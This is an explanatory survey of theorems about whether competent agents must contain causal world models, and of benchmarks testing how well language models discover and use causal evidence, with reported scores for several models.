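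Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need such a model. An agent needs only to rank the actions to pick the one most likely to work immediately, and the ranking doesn't determine how likely any of them is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer any limits on the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind.

They also tested agents that don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The transition probabilities recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Results from such a small environment are weak evidence about whether the method would work for a language model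 or a household robot.

The transition probabilities capture less causal knowledge than the full causal model. They describe what the agent's actions do, but not how variables that change at the same time affect each other. Suppose pressing a button turns on two lamps 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The button may control the first lamp, whose light sets off a sensor in the second, or it may control the second, whose light sets off a sensor in the first. The 80% figure is enough for any goal that involves pressing the button and lighting the lamps. But if someone removes the first lamp's bulb, the agent has to know which lamp sets off the other to predict whether the second will still light. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

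Two papers from 2026 weaken the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random, though the estimates are less precise, and to some agents that can't see the full state. It also shows that if every state looks the same to the agent, we can't infer the transition probabilities from what the agent does, because its best policy doesn't depend on them.

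Nayebi requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. Suppose one option would succeed 75% of the time and the other 25%. Always choosing the worse option would lose two thirds of the achievable success, so an agent that loses only 5% on such choices can choose wrongly at most 7.5% of the time. But if the chances are 51% and 49%, always choosing wrongly loses less than 4%. An agent with low regret therefore needs to make only the distinctions that clearly matter to its tasks. Nayebi also proves that even a policy that reveals the effects of every action doesn't generally determine counterfactuals.

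### Agents that have to work out what changed

In the theorem about changed environments, the agent receives a description of the change. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, because the information reaches the agent from outside the causal graph, whereas real agents have to use senses that are part of the world. For example, someone who moves to a rainy city notices the rain and buys an umbrella without anyone telling them that the climate has changed.

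Richens and Everitt reply that the assumption makes the agent's task easier. An agent that keeps its regret low without a description could also do so with one, by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. This is correct, but few agents could keep their regret low without a description. Without one, the doctor in the example could not tell whether a population has had the treatment for X, and no single decision is right for all populations. Even a doctor with a perfect causal model would therefore sometimes have high regret.

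*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to infer their environment from experience. Suppose a delivery robot works in two cities and comes to a junction that looks the same in both, but where it should turn left in one city and right in the other. The paper proves that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both cities, its memory at the junction must usually differ between them. For example, suppose a wrong turn lowers the robot's score by 10 points, the robot always reaches the junction, and its expected score in each city is at most 1 point below the best possible. If later rewards count about as much as earlier ones, someone who saw only the robot's memory at the junction could tell which city it was in at least 90% of the time.

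This result concerns what is inside the agent, since the robot acts on its memory. But the memory could be just the instruction "turn left", with no information about why. To recover the effects of actions in each city, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a range of test goals that depend on what happens next. An agent with such a memory can already predict much about the results of its actions, so this second theorem gives less support to the claim that competence requires a model.

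An agent with a causal model can use it to work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes an agent that assigns a probability to every combination of hidden state and possible change, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. A delivery rover could use this method to decide whether it is slipping because of the road surface or a mechanical fault. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a mathematical property standard planning algorithms rely on still holds when the agent doesn't know what has changed.

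### A model in the behaviour or in the agent

Saying that an agent has a "world model" usually means that it contains a representation of the world and uses it to decide what to do. The forum post objects that Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't establish that an agent has a world model in this sense, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares it to a classic result in decision theory. If a person's choices between bets satisfy certain rules, we can construct a utility function that explains them, but it doesn't follow that the person calculates utilities.

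The painkiller example supports the objection. Richens and Everitt suggest that the doctor could adapt to each new population by trial and error, giving the painkiller to some patients at random and seeing how they respond. We could then work out from the doctor's final decisions that X causes Y, even if the doctor had never heard of either disease, because the information would have come from the experiments in each population. Their claim about what agents must have learned therefore covers only agents that adapt without retraining.

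An agent could use a lookup table even without retraining. We can infer the probability 0.2 from the table entry "give the painkiller if q is below 0.5", although the table doesn't contain that number and the agent never calculates with it. But a complete table soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of variables, and each pair of interventions can be mixed in any proportion. A causal model could generate all the right decisions from far fewer numbers. That makes an internal model more plausible in an agent that handles many changes, but this argument about efficiency is not part of the proof.

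Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Researchers have to examine the agent's internal workings to find out whether it does. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and co-authors on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity represented the state of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new board, even if it could never occur in a game.

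Studying behaviour works even when a company keeps the inner workings of its AI model secret, and Richens and colleagues hope that it could help people check the plans of agents that know more than their supervisors. But it can miss knowledge that an agent doesn't act on. An agent that has an accurate model of its environment but plans badly may have high regret, and its choices would then reveal little of what it has learned.

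### How much causal knowledge real agents need

No real agent has low regret under every local intervention on every variable, including all the mixtures. The theorem's main implication for real agents is therefore that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly after some change. The theorem doesn't identify that change or how likely it is. The doctor with the arrow backwards makes mistakes in only some of the mixtures, and the error does no harm if those populations never occur. In the earlier test on 16 datasets, models that ignored causal structure were the most accurate after ordinary shifts. This is consistent with the theorem, since each model faced only a few shifts and didn't need low regret under all the others.

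Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than a complete model. How much less depends on which changes they cope with. Suppose the only change to the doctor's patients is that a randomly chosen share get a treatment that cures X. The painkiller is worth 0.6 points on average in the original population but −2 points among patients cured of X, so the best policy is to stop giving it once more than 23% of patients have had the treatment.

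A doctor who has learned this threshold needs no other causal knowledge to make the best decision every time. The doctor can't infer from the threshold that X causes Y, because it would be the same if the two diseases were unrelated, with 48% of patients having X and 20% having Y. The doctor would need to know more if a treatment for Y came into use. Curing Y would leave 40% of patients with X if the diseases are causally linked, and 48% if they are unrelated. The painkiller would then be worth −0.6 points on average in the first case and about −0.1 in the second, so the share of treated patients at which to stop giving it would also differ.

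## How well language models find and use causal evidence

An agent that copes with many kinds of change must have learned something about causes, but the theorems don't show where that knowledge came from. Language models get most of their training from predicting text that people wrote. They can learn some effects of actions this way, although some causality researchers thought this was impossible for a system that never acts during training. Current models answer many causal questions correctly, and the best can plan useful experiments on an unfamiliar system, though they still fail to repair it about half the time.

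### The argument from passive data

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that a system fitted to observed data learns only associations, which don't determine the effects of actions. He argued that a better training objective wouldn't help if the system still optimised some property of the data without reference to the world outside them. He wrote that no learning machine of the time could predict the effect of an intervention it hadn't encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes.

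On Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers*, a causality researcher recalls expecting ChatGPT to fail at causal questions. It correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer. The researcher thought this question might be too familiar and asked whether lung cancer causes smoking. ChatGPT correctly answered no.

Language models can learn causal facts from text because people write about the results of experiments. The argument that they can't, because text is observational data, wrongly treats text as a table of measurements. Text is observational data about what people write, and that includes experimental findings. For example, a physics textbook can state in one sentence that moving a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather, which a million days of barometer readings can't show.

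*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that data can include descriptions of causal structure. One of its examples is the published correlation between a country's chocolate consumption per person and its number of Nobel laureates. National wealth is the likely confounder, so eating more chocolate wouldn't produce more laureates. Records of chocolate consumption and laureates don't show this, but a system can learn it if the data also include a description of the causal graph.

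Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training text. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" that repeats what people have written about causes. It would also repeat their mistakes, which could explain why models answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

Their own tests support this only in part. They asked 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got them all right, but it may have seen the questions in an earlier version of the paper. They also asked six questions about chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered them all correctly. No training text contained facts about a Quab, so GPT-4 couldn't have answered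 by recalling them. It may have learned the general rule for chains from text, but applying a rule to a new case is more than repetition.

Pearl partly changed his mind. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked for his reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, which quotes the interview, Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he hadn't considered that training text might itself contain causal information. He thought the programs could simply cite it.

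### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A model that reads reports of experiments might learn how to experiment, as well as what the experiments found. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility.

Researchers trained a neural network to imitate an expert who worked on systems of five variables, A to E. The causal graph linking the variables changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. During training, the network only predicted the expert's actions and never acted itself.

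During training, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then asked the network to maximise E in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far. Follow-up tests showed that it could not succeed without intervening on the new system.

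This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem. The network had passively learned a procedure for obtaining and using causal information, but it got the information about each new system from its own interventions. Imitation was also easier because the expert acted on the results of its experiments, which the network also observed. If the expert had acted on private knowledge, the network would have been at risk of self-delusion.

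Lampinen and colleagues gave a similar problem to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, and it then had to solve a case where the answer was the third. It succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

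The researchers conclude that language models may be able to do more than repeat causal facts, because their training text describes many interventions and explains the outcomes. They still expect models trained on their own actions to develop more reliable strategies than models that learn passively. The systems they studied were small enough for the expert to test every relevant variable, which is rarely possible in a factory or a hospital.

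### Finding a fault with 15 experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on a harder version of the problem. In its repair test, a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has lost output, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The model can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. In each experiment, it either records 400 units as they are running or tries chosen settings on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run code to analyse the results.

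The controls have realistic names, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work helps little. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day when the best setting is about 26. This error keeps the plants from taking up a nutrient, which damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because the planting date affects both of them and yield.

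The score compares the recommended fix with the best one that an exhaustive search by the benchmark's own software could find. If U is the average true output, then

score = [U(recommended fix) − U(no change)] / [U(best fix) − U(no change)]

with negative values counted as zero. A fix passes at 0.9 or above. Correcting the irrigation raises the greenhouse's weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. If that is the best fix, a setting that gave 970 would score 280/350 = 0.8 and fail.

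The model must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that are misleadingly correlated with output, and giving the direction in which each effective control works. Its average score over these items must be at least 0.8. If there is only one effective control, a model that names the wrong signal for the hidden cause fails, because its average can be at most 2/3.

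Each system has one of nine causal structures, designed so that a fix chosen from correlations without testing usually fails. The table gives the percentage of systems that three models fixed, whether or not they explained the fault:

| Structure | The difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal looks like a cause because of a common cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
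| Selection | The records leave out some cases | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Reversal | Correlations point to the wrong direction of change | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting affects the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| Surrogate | A control improves the reported output but not the real one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Synergy | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
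| Competing causes | Two separate faults each reduce output | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second fault | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 540 systems, and those for the other two models come from three attempts at a set of 54.

On the smaller set, GPT-6 Astra both fixed and explained 43% of the systems, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights scored below 4%. Scores varied between attempts, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31% on its three. Chen and colleagues published these results in October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they may understate what the best models can do now.

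### Where the investigations stop

Because every experiment runs on a known causal model, Chen and colleagues could check how far each investigation got. These are the percentages of systems in which a model reached each step on its first attempt:

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a fix that works | Recommended a fix that works | Also explained the fault |
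|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT models usually found a control that mattered, but often missed the right dose or a second control that had to be changed with it. Claude Opus 5.5 failed more often at an earlier step, either by not testing the effective controls or by moving them the wrong way. Models that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they could recognise success, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause.

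A short script did almost as well as the best model at finding fixes. The script records one batch of data, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output, and tests the top three in both directions. It then searches for the best dose of one or two controls. On the smaller set, it fixed 51% of the systems, compared with an average of 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On all 540 systems, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

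The script succeeds because it uses correlations only to decide what to test. If a correlation suggests lowering a control that should be raised, the script corrects the error by testing both directions. A model can therefore fix about half of these systems by methodical search, without much causal reasoning. The script explains the fault poorly, though, and a good explanation is better evidence than a successful fix that a model has worked out the causal structure.

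The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. The script keeps all its data, while a model is shown only its latest result and its own notes, and has to write code to look at older data. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full history of its investigation, it fixed 65% of the systems and also explained 56%. Claude Opus 5.5 went from fixing 39% to 52%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't clearly improve, so poor record-keeping explains only some of the failures.

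The script fixed none of the systems with two faults, and the models fixed almost none. GPT-6 Astra fixed one of 18 with competing causes, and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed one of 60. The scoring partly explains this. If one fault accounts for 60% of the lost output and the other for 40%, correcting only the first scores 0.6, which is a large improvement but not a pass. An agent that stops when output rises will therefore fail, even if it reasoned perfectly about the first fault. The models rarely recommended fixes for both faults. In three of the systems with a hidden subtype, Claude Opus 5.5 identified exactly which group to treat but left out the fix for the second fault.

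Fifteen experiments are also few for such a search, since testing 25 controls one at a time, in both directions, would take 50. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed and explained 30% of the systems with 30 experiments, compared with 17% with 15. Chen and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their record of steps whether a failure came from poor causal reasoning, poor statistics or an inefficient search.

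### When someone else asks the question

The same benchmark includes 50 easier questions that specify what to find out, such as whether changing one variable affects another. A model can request samples from the hidden system, with or without an intervention, and has to answer within four turns. Nine of 17 models got 96% or more right with at least one version of the software that ran them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

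The models that did best on these questions were not the best at repairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all of them correctly but fixed and explained only 13% of the faulty systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on the questions and 2% on repairs. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% on the questions, depending on the software. A high score on such questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will investigate a problem by itself.

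Decisions were also harder when the model had to improve one outcome without harming another, such as helping a screening programme detect more illness without causing more false alarms. Average accuracy across all 17 models was between 45% and 55%. To succeed, a model has to compare the effects of several interventions on both outcomes within its four turns.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests a different skill, analysing data that someone else has collected. Each task includes a story that describes a causal system and a table of data generated from that system. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody measured it. The model has to list the variables that an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation, or report that no adjustment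 would work.

Some of the effects are not identifiable, so the only correct response to questions about them is to decline to answer. A forecasting benchmark can't test this, because a model can always calculate some number from a table of data. This benchmark also replaces some variables with noisy measurements, which makes an effect harder to estimate without changing whether it is identifiable.

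In an exam of 100 tasks, about 34 had answers that were simply right or wrong, including questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of these right, compared with 81% for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a difference of five tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69%, which understates its ability because its provider's safety filters blocked some of the tasks. The models differed less on numerical estimates. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.084 on the benchmark's scale, slightly worse than the 0.080 of GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights.

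GPT-6 Astra did very well when it had a description of the causal structure and a clear question, and much less well when it had to discover the structure by experiment. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to compare 96% and 43% directly, but both results are consistent with choosing experiments being the harder part.

### Shortcuts in generated tests

ACED and CausalDS both create new systems on demand, so a model can't pass by memorising answers, but it could still use subtler shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no causal questions from templates. Recent models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, and many papers have treated such scores as evidence of causal reasoning.

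CLadder's questions follow patterns that make causal reasoning unnecessary. Many give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether giving the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. It would give the wrong answer in the earlier hospital example, where treated patients recovered less often although the treatment helped. A test with too few such cases can't show whether a model understands confounding.

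Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It averaged 87%. They also trained four small language models on CLadder examples. These models scored between 52% and 64% at first. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000, even though the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest. Copies of CLadder's questions are widespread on the internet, so the leading models may have learned the same patterns in training, but nobody outside the companies that built them can check this. Newer models are more capable in general, which could also explain the rise in scores over time.

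In a more direct test, researchers deleted information that the reasoning requires. Without the description of the causal graph, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models may have inferred the graph from the remaining numbers. A question that gives recovery rates for mild and severe cases, for example, suggests adjusting for severity. But the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the researchers deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer. They could not have done the calculation the question asks for, though real-world knowledge about the things named in a question could explain some of their success. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to almost zero.

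On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another group, the leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the skills behind high CLadder scores don't carry over. But the result is hard to interpret, because the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench. A random forest can't reason about causes, so CounterBench must contain surface patterns of its own, which the language models for some reason failed to use.

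*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys tests based on written descriptions of events. It reports that many use multiple-choice questions, which a model may answer from superficial clues. Few of the tests ask what an action would do. The survey also describes models that judged simple cause-and-effect pairs accurately but did much worse when several causes of different strengths contributed to an event. Early GPT models often reported causes where there were none, perhaps because writers use words like "therefore" to mark a cause but seldom mention that two events are unrelated.

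Language models may be able to learn causal reasoning even if they can pass a test by using a shortcut. Training examples with known answers are rare because experiments are expensive and nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes. To produce more, *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses language models to write structural causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual in the simulated system.

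Their training systems used meaningless variable names, so models couldn't answer from memory. Models trained on these systems improved on medical questions they hadn't seen and on tests built by other groups, and they did better than larger models from the same family that lacked this training. This is good evidence that models can learn formal causal reasoning. But the questions describe every mechanism in full, so the training teaches models to work out the consequences of a causal model, not to find one.

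### Planning a study of a real policy

Researchers who study real policies rarely have a description of the mechanisms or a simulator. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) is a test built from 744 published social science studies. The model is given the background, the policy and the aim of the research, but no causal graph, and has to propose a design for estimating the policy's effect. For a tax cut intended to raise regional output, it might compare regions before and after the change. It must also specify the variables, the assumptions the comparison needs, and how to check them.

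GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 0.578 out of 1, and chose the same kind of statistical model as the published study in 49.3% of cases. Dividing the work among several specialised agents raised scores by up to 25.1%. GPT-5.1 is older than the leading models in ACED and CausalDS, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the current leaders would do.

Some of the proposed designs may also have scored low despite being sound, because the grader compares each one with the design in the published study, and there is often more than one reasonable way to estimate an effect. A model could instead gain points by recalling a study from its training data. ACED avoids both problems by running the recommended fix on a simulated system, but researchers can't rerun a tax reform to find out which design would have given the right answer.
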